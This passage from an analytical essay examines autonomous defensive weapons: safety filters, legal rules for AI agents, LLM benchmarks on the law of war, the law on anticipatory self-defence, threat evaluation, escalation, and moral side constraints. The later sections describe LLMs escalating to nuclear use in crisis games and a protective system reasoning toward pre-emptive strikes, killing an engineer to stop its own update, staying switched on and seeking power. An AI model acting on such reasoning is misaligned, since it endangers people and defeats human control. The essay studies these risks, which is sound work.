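where ḣ(u) is how fast h changes if the drone makes that movement, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The drone may approach the corridor, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If α(h) is h/2, with distance in metres and time in seconds, the drone may approach at up to 50 metres a second from 100 metres away, at 10 from 20 metres away, and not at all at the edge. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives the general definition: h is a control barrier function if, everywhere in the safe region, at least one available action satisfies the condition.

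The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the control software commanded. If the software commands an approach at 30 metres a second, the filter leaves the speed unchanged at a distance of 100 metres but reduces it to 20 at 40 metres. A drone that starts outside the corridor will stay outside, however bad its control software is. This assumes that engineers have modelled the drone's motion accurately, that its position estimate is correct, and that wind never pushes it harder than its motors can resist.

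Finding a suitable h is easy for one drone and one straight boundary, but *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that doing so by hand is generally difficult. The filter can also stop the machine from doing its job while keeping it safe. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), adding a filter can create resting points that the original software did not have. A guard drone chasing an intruder across the corridor might stop at the edge and hover there, even though it could have flown around. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) shows how to design control software for a simple class of machines that is safe, still reaches its goal, and never needs the filter to step in.

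These filters could limit where a gun points as well as where a drone flies. If h were the angle between the barrel and the nearest friendly ship, the filter would stop the barrel before it pointed at the ship. That might have prevented the death on the USS Iwo Jima, provided the filter had that ship's position.

A filter that changes an action as little as possible does not necessarily minimize force. Suppose the control software issues a command to fire 200 rounds at a drone, the filter's limit is 150, and 20 would be enough. The filter will allow 150, because that is the permitted number closest to 200. It enforces an upper limit on force, but another part of the system has to find the smallest amount that would be enough, as necessity requires.

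### Legal rules for AI agents

The governor's designers had to translate every rule into logic themselves. Since 2025, researchers have proposed standard formats for organisations to write rules for AI agents, which are programs that act on their own to pursue a goal. *Policy Cards* (2025) includes an example for an assistant that plans drone missions for a military coalition. The card forbids any use of weapons without a person involved and requires human approval of every target, checks for friendly forces, and a permanent log of overrides. A computer can enforce these rules reliably because they require so little judgment. They would also prevent an interceptor from firing unless a crew member approved each shot.

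*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger scheme that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person and checks its actions against a digital legal document as it acts. Some of the document's clauses are fixed tests, while others need software to interpret them. For defence, the document would be the mission plan, with the rules of engagement as clauses, and the agent could use force only if each designated officer's check allowed it. This would make it much clearer who authorised an action, but the software could still misinterpret a clause. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

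### Language models that read the rules

A language model can read rules of engagement in a lawyer's original wording, so nobody has to translate them into formal logic. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. When a command or an alert comes in, a search program picks the three most relevant rules from a list. A language model reads them along with the robots' positions and writes a plan, such as sending a ground robot to check who is in an unknown vehicle. The same model, with different instructions, then checks whether the plan follows the rules.

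Solanki and colleagues gave four small models the same ten commands. One command was to send everything to the east gate immediately, which would break a rule that every gate must have a guard. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, passed all ten tests and took 4.17 seconds on average. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every test in several categories, including commands that conflict with the rules.

The design is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 25 percent. The main measure of success was the judging model's verdict, and the judge may miss the same errors as the planner because both are the same model. The search step picks rules largely by how many words they share with the command, so it may fail to retrieve the one rule that forbids a plan if that rule uses different words. Four seconds is also most of the time a ship's gun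 has to stop a missile.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models know and apply the law, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military doctrine. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 percent. One question asks how much force a unit may use in self-defence. The correct answer is that the force may exceed the intensity of the attack but not what is required to deal with it, which is the functional approach to proportionality. Choosing that answer from three options is much easier than deciding how many rounds are required.

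*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the real task by asking nine models to recommend actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the situations that tested compliance, and Llama-3.2-3B in 31 percent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total. Models broke the law mostly because they did not notice that a rule applied, and reasoning step by step before answering helped.

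The models that would fit on a weapon did worst. The three small ones took about 30 seconds per decision on a laptop, long enough for a missile flying at 300 metres a second to cover nine kilometres. Compressing a model makes it faster, but heavy compression cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance to 7.5 percent. Stronger models have come out since Li and colleagues ran their tests in early 2026, so the top scores are probably out of date, but the gap between a large model in a data centre and a small one on a drone may last longer.

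Unlike a fixed limit in code, a model's standards for acceptable harm can loosen during a crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three older models play countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets, and the average civilian harm they accepted per strike, on Drinkall's scale, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

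There is good reason to put firm limits outside the model. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a server that passes a language model's commands to a drone and refuses any that would break a geofence. In 49 trials, the model declined the dangerous order. The drone stayed safe, but those trials provided no evidence about the geofence because it had nothing to block. Tests of such an outer limit have to use a model that issues commands the limit should block.

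### Does the code need to capture the whole legal term?

Many lawyers and philosophers think this effort is misguided, because terms such as "proportionate" and "excessive" have no fixed meaning that a programmer could copy; what they mean depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. Nallur concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to tell whether a response is proportional. The governor's table does not really solve this problem, since someone still has to decide that a target is a 3 and that the damage is "low". Language models can handle such open-ended terms, the best of them fairly well, but they offer no guarantee.

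A rule written as code can cover only part of what "proportionate" means. Traffic law requires people to drive at a reasonable speed, which a machine can't measure, but it also sets limits that a machine can check, such as 50 kilometres an hour on a particular street. Officers and lawyers can likewise write a narrow rule for one place, well within what almost anyone would call proportionate, and have a person decide everything else. Li and colleagues' experiment offers some support, because three experts in military law broke proportionality down into a checklist based on past cases. But they used it to grade recommendations afterwards, which is easier than writing a rule for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

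For the town with the drone overhead, such a rule might let the system jam any unknown drone in closed airspace, but shoot without a person's approval only when the expected number of bystander deaths is below 0.01. Over empty fields, it could do both. Over the houses, where shooting would kill one bystander on average, it could still jam the drone but would need a person's approval to shoot.

This reply works, but the added caution can mean more deaths. Expected deaths stay at 0.55 if someone answers in time and approves the shot, but rise to 3.1 if nobody answers. Whoever writes the narrow rule accepts that difference so that the machine never decides by itself to risk killing people in their homes.

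## Can a machine tell an attack that has begun from one that might come?

All the calculations in the town example assumed a figure for the chance that the drone was attacking. That chance is close to 100 percent for a rocket already in the air, but for an armed drone hovering outside a town, someone has to estimate it from indirect signs. The law is also much less clear about whether the town may shoot at the drone.

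### The law on striking first

International lawyers sort defensive force largely by how far the attack has got.

| Type of force | State of the attack | Usual legal view |
|---|---|---|
| Response after impact | It has landed | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |
| Interceptive defence | It is on its way | Lawful |
| Anticipatory force | It is about to start | Lawyers disagree |
| Preventive force | It might come some day | Most lawyers reject this |

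Anticipatory and preventive force are both forms of pre-emption. Timing also limits force used after an attack. Kleczkowska notes that the longer a state waits to respond, the harder it becomes to tell self-defence from an illegal reprisal. A gun that returns fire at a mortar crew within seconds may stop the next shell. An hour later the crew has probably driven off, so firing then looks more like punishment.

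Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers such as Tom Ruys and Olivier Corten take this literally and conclude that the right begins only with the attack. Others, including Derek Bowett, would allow force against a threatened attack. A common argument for this view is that Article 51 calls the right "inherent", so the Charter must have kept an older and wider right.

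That older right is usually traced to the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River at night and burned it. In 1841 US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in a letter that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His wording is now the usual starting point for defining imminence.

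The formula is an odd one to give a computer, which can deliberate at length in a moment too short for a person to deliberate at all. A modern version that Kleczkowska quotes is easier to apply. Under this version, an attack is imminent if there is no time to try peaceful measures that have a reasonable chance of averting it. A machine could estimate part of this by comparing the seconds left with the seconds that a warning or jamming would take, but the comparison assumes that an attack is coming.

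Some governments have interpreted "imminent threat" much more broadly. The 2002 US National Security Strategy proposed adapting the concept and defended acting even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, which would leave a machine following that instruction with almost nothing to measure.

When an attack begins is open to argument. The lawyer Yoram Dinstein holds that an attack is complete once someone presses the button, and that the impact is a technicality. This test works well for missiles. Dinstein also argued that the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, because Japan had committed itself to the attack. Yet the fleet sailed with orders to turn back if negotiations succeeded. Radar would have shown the same ships on the same course whether or not Japan meant to recall them.

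### The questions a programmer would have to answer

Kleczkowska concludes that autonomous weapons may intercept but should not carry out anticipatory or preventive strikes. Weapons such as Iron Dome react to an attack under way and do not strike first, so Kleczkowska considers their legality indisputable. (This is a little too strong. The Phalanx gun on the Yūgiri was also meant for interception, and it shot down an aircraft that was attacking nobody.)

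Kleczkowska argues that before letting a weapon strike first, a state would have to tell the programmer what "anticipatory", "pre-emptive" and "preventive" mean, and when a threat requires such a strike. The state would also have to specify which data the weapon should analyse and how it should use them to decide. The weapon would need some way to establish that force was the last resort, and to choose a target and judge proportionality when there had been no attack.

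Proportionality may be the hardest question to answer before an attack begins. The quantitative approach compares the response with the attack, but no attack has happened yet. The functional approach requires predicting the size of an attack that may never happen.

Kleczkowska adds that the circumstances of an anticipatory strike are even harder to foresee than those of an attack that has begun, which would make the weapon less predictable. A mistake could also start a war. Kleczkowska thinks the weapon's strike would normally count as the state's own act, with all the legal duties that follow. For these reasons, Kleczkowska expects states to use machines at most to assess the threat and to leave a human to authorise the strike.

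American practice is more permissive, at least for human commanders. The Pentagon's standing rules of engagement give commanders a right and a duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Under the rules, hostile intent means the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. A captain may therefore fire first at an aircraft if its behaviour shows that it is about to fire.

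These rules rely on an officer to judge what behaviour demonstrates intent. If programmers copied them into an autonomous defensive system, they would have to list that behaviour, and the system would then do what Kleczkowska wants to rule out.

### How a computer estimates a threat

Air defence crews call this job threat evaluation, and computers have long helped with it. The computer starts with geometry. Let r be an aircraft's position relative to the ship and v its velocity relative to the ship. If neither changes course or speed, they will be closest after

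t = −(r · v) / |v|²,

and the distance between them will then be |r + vt|. An aircraft 30 kilometres east and 2 kilometres north of a stationary ship, flying due west at 250 metres a second, will pass 2 kilometres away in 120 seconds. A small distance and a short time both raise its threat score.

The computer or the crew then adds other signs:

- **Identification signals.** A friendly military aircraft's coded reply is strong evidence, but a missing one proves little, because neutral aircraft don't have the code and equipment breaks.
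- **Route and height.** Airliners mostly keep to known corridors and climb or cruise high up, while an attacker may fly low to stay hidden.
- **Emissions.** A radar of a type that guides missiles suggests a combat aircraft, especially if it is pointing at the ship.
- **Reaction to warnings.** An aircraft that turns away after a radio call is probably harmless. One that carries on may be hostile or may not have heard.

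Most of these signs show that an aircraft could attack, or is in a good position to, but are much weaker evidence that its pilot has decided to. A fighter on patrol can look identical to one on an attack run until the last minute. An opponent can also manipulate the signs, by sending a civil code from a bomber or flying an unarmed jet straight at a ship to see how the ship responds.

A designer can use probabilities to combine the signs. Observing a sign multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by how many times more often hostile aircraft show that sign than harmless ones do. If 95 percent of attackers ignore radio warnings and so do 20 percent of harmless aircraft, silence multiplies the odds by 4.75, so the result depends heavily on the starting odds.

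### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and the system raises an alarm for 99 percent of hostile tracks and 1 percent of harmless ones. Over 100,000 tracks, it will detect 99 of the 100 hostile ones and raise 999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, will be correct.

If one track in ten were hostile, as might happen during heavy fighting, the same detector would be right about 92 percent of the time. A system that did well in a war could therefore be dangerous in a tense peace, even with the same sensors and software. Testers who fill their trials with attacks can likewise overestimate how reliable a system would be in peacetime.

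A second detector helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. An equally good second alarm would then raise the probability that an attack is real from 9 percent to about 91 percent. But if both detectors use the same flight path data, an airliner that sets off a false alarm in one will probably set off the other, and the second alarm adds almost no information.

Nine percent may still be enough to justify firing. Let p be the chance that the object is attacking, M the number of deaths a shot would prevent if it is, and F the number of deaths a shot would cause if it isn't. Holding fire costs pM deaths on average, and firing costs (1 − p)F. Firing is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which happens when

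p > F / (F + M).

Suppose an attack on a ship would kill 30 sailors and a shot would certainly prevent it. The table gives the threshold for three kinds of harmless object the ship might hit by mistake. The last column adds a 1 percent chance that the mistake starts fighting that kills 5,000 people, which adds 50 deaths on average.

| Object hit by mistake | Deaths on board or below | Threshold | Threshold with risk of war |
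|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed object over empty sea | 0.1 | 0.3% | 63% |
| Two-seat military jet | 2 | 6% | 63% |
| Airliner | 290 | 91% | 92% |

An alarm that is 9 percent likely to be right would justify firing at the drone or the jet if only the immediate deaths counted, but it justifies none of the three shots once the risk of war is included. Designers can measure how often an interceptor hits its target, but they have no good way to measure how often a mistake starts a war. For uncrewed objects, the threshold for firing depends almost entirely on a guess about that risk.

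The system also may not be able to tell which row of the table applies. If one in ten harmless objects that trigger the alarm is an airliner and the rest are jets, a mistake kills about 31 people on average, not counting deaths in any war that follows, and the threshold is about 51 percent. Giving extra weight to deaths the system causes, as λ does in the harm formula, raises the threshold further.

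### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain decided to launch two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

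The ship had Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air defence system. Navy investigators later recovered its data tapes, which differed sharply from what people in the ship's combat centre had told the captain.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height near the time of firing | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and increasing |
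| Identification code | Civil | A military code that the crew linked to F-14 fighters |

The investigators concluded that stress and an expectation of attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. Someone had reported a possible F-14 early on, and later information seemed to fit. The military code that an operator saw may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment was still set to receive signals from that range after the airliner had flown on. The crew checked a timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. They also sent warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

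The display made the error easier to make. It showed altitude as a number on a small screen, without indicating whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare the number with earlier readings from memory. Officers on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, were tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

A program that fired only at aircraft descending towards the ship would have spared the airliner, because the recorded data correctly showed it climbing. But this does not show that the machine should have made the decision, because the crew had reason to fear waiting too long. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles at the USS Stark in the same waters, killing 37 sailors, after the frigate's crew had watched it approach and not fired.

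Computers can also mistake a friendly aircraft for an attack. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado after its computer classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew believed the computer, and both airmen died. More doubt about the computer's conclusion would have saved them, whereas the Vincennes crew would have saved lives by making better use of their computer's data.

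### When two defensive systems react to each other

Threat evaluation becomes harder when the other side also has a machine, because each machine treats the other's precautions as signs of hostility. Suppose a destroyer's system switches from searching the sky to closely tracking a foreign patrol aircraft. Close tracking often comes before a missile launch, so the aircraft's own protective system starts jamming. Jamming often comes before an attack, so the destroyer's system fires. Neither side wanted a fight, and both systems followed rules that sound defensive.

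A simple model shows when two systems reacting to each other will escalate until they open fire. Each has an alert level, where 1 means routine watching and 5 means opening fire. If each sets its level to 1.2 times the other's, a level of 1 passes 5 after nine steps, which takes nine seconds at one step a second. If one of them instead responds at 0.8 times the other's level, each full exchange multiplies the alert level by 0.96 and the crisis fades. One restrained system can therefore bring both alert levels down, but only if the other doesn't react too strongly, and the restrained system's designers probably can't find out how strongly the other will react.

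The destroyer also miscalculated the odds of an attack. If 80 percent of attackers jam but only 2 percent of harmless aircraft do so unprovoked, jamming multiplies the odds of an attack by 40. But if 60 percent of harmless aircraft jam once a ship is closely tracking them, the correct multiplier is only about 1.3. A careful programmer would make the system record its own recent actions and discount reactions that they might have caused.

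BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that American and Chinese experts warned of the same danger in network defence during a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. One country might mistake an automatic defensive response for a deliberate attack, they said, and retaliate before officials knew what had happened. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. A hotline could help after the first exchange, but not within nine seconds.

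There is no real case of two autonomous defences starting a war, so most of the evidence comes from wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes one in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The players set the systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate. Using autonomy as a signal looks particularly risky for a defensive system, because it gives commanders a reason to remove supervision just when misreading the other side would do the most harm.

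RAND calls the work exploratory, and a game can show that such an accident is possible but not how likely it is. Keating (2026), who played in a more recent game at Stanford's Hoover Institution, reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that a defensive system with AI also drove a crisis over Taiwan out of control in that game. But the script was written to raise that possibility. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that arguments of this kind generally make strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. A government that doesn't trust its own machines might instead become more careful with them.

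### Crisis games between language models

Researchers have also let language models play the leaders. These experiments matter if armed forces use such models to judge whether another country is about to attack, but they have little relevance to a missile interceptor, which contains no language model.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

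Under the rule most relevant here, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model's side. At least one such accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Like a radar, the opponent could detect the action but not the intention behind it, so it could not tell an accident from a decision. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway because backing down would look weak.

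*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. It tested eight models on 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose nuclear threats or use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, but use always stayed below 2 percent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of those prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

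Inconsistency is a serious defect in anything that has to apply a threshold, and wording can change a model's choices. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points, though it had no significant effect on five of the eight models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language. The models read the same nine rounds of rising tension between two invented countries and chose the final move for the only one with nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

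It is unclear how much of the escalation comes from the models themselves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute. The models kept finding ways to de-escalate, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's picked from a menu, and League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say which difference mattered. If it was the instruction to settle the dispute, then what people tell a defensive system to do could matter more than the model's own tendencies.

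None of these experiments measures how a real crisis would go. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* objects that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), included 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that its models were significantly more aggressive than the people. The models in these studies are now some way behind the best available, and newer ones may behave differently.

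### "Never fire before launch"

A designer could avoid most of these judgements by allowing the system to use force only against a weapon someone has already launched. The Vincennes would not have fired at Flight 655 under this rule, because the airliner launched nothing. Two systems that both followed it could track and jam each other without either firing. The rule would also stop Gould and Hamilton's swarm from driving away soldiers who have not attacked.

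A rule against firing before the enemy launches still needs a reliable way to detect a launch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would have been much larger and reported a false alarm. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A machine that obeyed the rule could have fired in response to that signal. The rule is much safer if it also limits the target to the launched weapon, because interceptors fired at the supposed missiles would have had nothing to hit.

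The launch rule is harder to apply to a drone that is itself the bomb. Such a drone may take off hours before its operator chooses a target, and from the ground it may look just like a drone that only carries a camera. If the rule counts take-off as launch, the town can shoot at anything that might be an attack drone, which brings back the problem of intent. If only the final dive counts, the town may have just a few seconds to respond.

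The main drawback of the rule in general is that it leaves less time to respond. A missile fired from 30 kilometres away at 300 metres a second reaches a ship in 100 seconds. At 1,700 metres a second, about five times the speed of sound, it takes less than 18. A bomb dropped by a drone from 100 metres lands in about four and a half seconds, and few towns have anything that could hit it as it falls.

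Waiting is also more dangerous when one attacker can launch several missiles. Suppose a jet carries four missiles and the ship stops each one 80 percent of the time. If the ship waits, 0.8 missiles get through on average. If it shoots at the jet first, also with an 80 percent chance of success, the average falls to 0.16. At 30 deaths a hit, waiting leads to about 19 more deaths on average when the jet really is attacking. With the earlier allowance for the risk of war, shooting first would save lives on average only if the system were at least 73 percent sure of an attack. A peacetime alarm with a 9 percent chance of being right falls far below that threshold, but in a war, when most approaching jets may be hostile, a rule of waiting would often lead to more deaths.

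In a war the rule would also be stricter than the law, which generally allows each side to attack the other's military aircraft whether or not they have fired. A navy could reasonably keep the rule for its machines in peacetime and let a commander lift it once fighting begins. A person could also authorise an exception in the seconds before a first shot, as Kleczkowska suggests, but would have the same radar picture that the captain of the Vincennes had, and perhaps less time.

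## Why might a system told to protect people strike first?

Even a system that judged every threat correctly might strike first if its goal were to prevent deaths, because striking first can lead to fewer expected deaths than waiting. Suppose an autonomous defensive system guards a town, and a militia keeps rockets in a depot across the border. Each month there is a 1 percent chance that the militia will fire a salvo that kills ten people, so waiting leads to 0.1 expected deaths a month. Destroying the depot would end the threat for good but kill 0.6 people on average, mostly villagers who live nearby. Assume both figures are exactly right.

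Over one month, waiting is clearly better. Over ten months, waiting leads to 1.0 expected deaths and striking still leads to 0.6, so a system that minimises expected deaths over ten months will strike. Even with accurate information, it will strike on the first day, before the militia has fired anything, because delay only adds to the total. Waiting five months and then striking would lead to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 expected deaths.

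The example optimistically assumes that the strike provokes no retaliation. But a single round of retaliation would only increase the one-off harm, and harm that recurs every month will eventually add up to more than any one-off harm.

### Weighting the deaths the system causes

A designer might try to prevent this by making each death the system causes count as several deaths, much as λ does in the harm formula. If the weight is w and the system looks T months ahead, it counts the harm from striking as 0.6w and the harm from waiting as 0.1T, so it strikes whenever w is less than T/6.

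| Months counted | Expected deaths from waiting | The system strikes if the weight is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 167 |

A weight of 10 seems very cautious, since the system would let nine people die rather than kill one. It prevents the strike over ten months but permits it over 100. With any finite weight, the strike becomes the better option once the horizon is long enough.

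### Rules that the goal cannot outweigh

The alternative is a side constraint, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a limit on what an agent may do that is not traded against its goal. A program with such a constraint would first delete the forbidden options, then choose the best of the rest. A rule such as "never use force against people who have not launched an attack" rules out the strike on the depot whether the system looks ten months ahead or a thousand.

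Nozick himself was concerned with people's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that the right not to be killed forbids you to kill one innocent person even if nothing else will stop a murderer from killing three others. This differs from a goal of minimising murders, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* illustrates that goal with someone who punishes a person they know to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more people's rights.

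A designer could easily write a goal where a side constraint is needed. A machine told to minimise wrongful killings would shoot an innocent person to prevent three murders. Telling it to minimise only the wrongful killings it commits itself wouldn't fully solve the problem. If it predicted that a faulty software update would make it kill two people next month, it could reduce its total by killing the engineer who was about to install the update. A side constraint against wrongful killing would forbid this, because it rules out a wrongful killing now no matter how many later ones that killing would prevent.

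Many philosophers find this puzzling. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, wrote that such views have an "air of paradox". If wrongful killing is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid one wrongful killing that would prevent several others. In the depot example, the rule means that over 100 months the town accepts ten expected deaths so that its machine does not cause 0.6.

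Nozick replied that people lead separate lives. When someone sacrifices one person to save three, that person loses everything for the sake of others, and no larger being exists that gains more than it loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a utilitarian can favour the smaller loss without believing in any larger being. *Constraints, you, and your victims* (Steuwer, 2023) offers a different defence, based on the relation between an agent and the people it would victimise.

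Both replies suit a person better than a machine, because a machine may not be able to wrong anyone. The designers and the townspeople are more like onlookers, and *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* argues that onlookers have no good reason to hope that someone else obeys such a constraint when breaking it would do more good. On that view, the town should want its machine to destroy the depot.

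The town has practical reasons to want the constraint even if the philosophical paradox has no solution. Nobody really knows whether the monthly risk is 1 percent, and if it is a tenth of that, a strike justified by the risk over ten months would kill people to prevent very little harm. If the militia knows that the machine may attack an idle depot, it also has a reason to fire its rockets before it loses them.

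But reasons based on consequences leave room for exceptions when the consequences are bad enough. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when obeying them would bring about "catastrophic moral horror". Suppose the rule lapsed once waiting would lead to 1,000 expected deaths. The depot would take 10,000 months to reach that figure, so the exception would hardly matter there. A rival with a 1 percent chance each year of killing 100,000 people would reach it in one year. The machine would then go back to deciding by expected deaths in the case where a mistaken first strike would be most disastrous.

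### Constraints when every shot is risky

A ban on killing innocent people is also hard to apply under uncertainty. Any shot at a drone could drop wreckage that kills someone, and any target might turn out to be harmless. If the ban forbids every action that might kill an innocent person, the system may never fire.

Telling the system to do whatever is in fact right doesn't help, because it has to choose before it knows the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. The first will relieve it but not cure it. Of the other two, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the first drug, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. Similarly, a town facing two drones it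 can't tell apart, one carrying a bomb and the other medicine, may do best to turn both back with a jammer, even though that is certain to delay the medicine.

The natural fix is a probability threshold. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but we don't know whether the skier means to kill anyone. On the threshold view, we may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is low enough.

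Smith and Jackson then add a second skier on another slope, who threatens another ten people. Suppose the rule permits shooting only when the risk of killing an innocent person is below 5 percent, and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. If those chances are independent, shooting both skiers carries a 7.8 percent risk of killing at least one innocent person, so the rule seems to permit each shot on its own but forbid taking both.

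The difficulty grows with the number of shots, and a defensive system might fire a hundred. If each shot has a 1 percent chance of killing an innocent person, the chance that at least one of 100 shots does so is 63 percent. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, the limit for each shot would have to be about 0.01 percent, which few systems could meet. The designer has to decide whether the threshold covers a shot, a night or a whole war, because the constraint doesn't specify this.

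Setting the threshold also brings back the trade-offs the constraint was meant to exclude. A fixed threshold of 1 percent would allow a shot with a 0.9 percent risk to protect an empty truck and forbid one with a 1.1 percent risk to protect a thousand people. If the designer instead lets the threshold rise with the number of people in danger, the system is weighing lives again.

Still, uncertainty weakens a constraint much less in the depot case. The system has clear evidence that the militia has not launched anything, so a strike would almost certainly break a rule against firing first, and no sensible threshold would allow it. The rule is harder to apply when the target may or may not be attacking now.

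### Why protection favours power

A system that could plan beyond a single strike would find other actions that also help it protect people. More interceptors and radars would let it stop more rockets. Disabling a rival's weapons would leave fewer rockets to stop. The system would also have to survive and stay switched on, since otherwise it could protect nobody. Gould and Hamilton's rules allow their machine to kill to survive if its loss would leave people exposed.

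The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals may all pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, because those aims make success more likely. The final goal can be benign. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a very capable AI system to cure cancer as fast as possible. The system gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to test treatments.

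Protective goals are especially likely to lead a system to seek power because they are never finished. A delivery robot has no further use for power once it has delivered the parcel. But a defensive system told to ensure that no rocket ever hits the town can always reduce the risk a little more, and the most thorough way would be to control everyone who could build a rocket.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

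POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula leaves out because the agent is already there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A switched-off state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of the two states' rewards.

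The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Take two separate sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger contains a copy of the smaller once we relabel some states. Then take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. At least as many shuffles make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. (The theorem also requires that the two sets share no states with the other outcomes available.)

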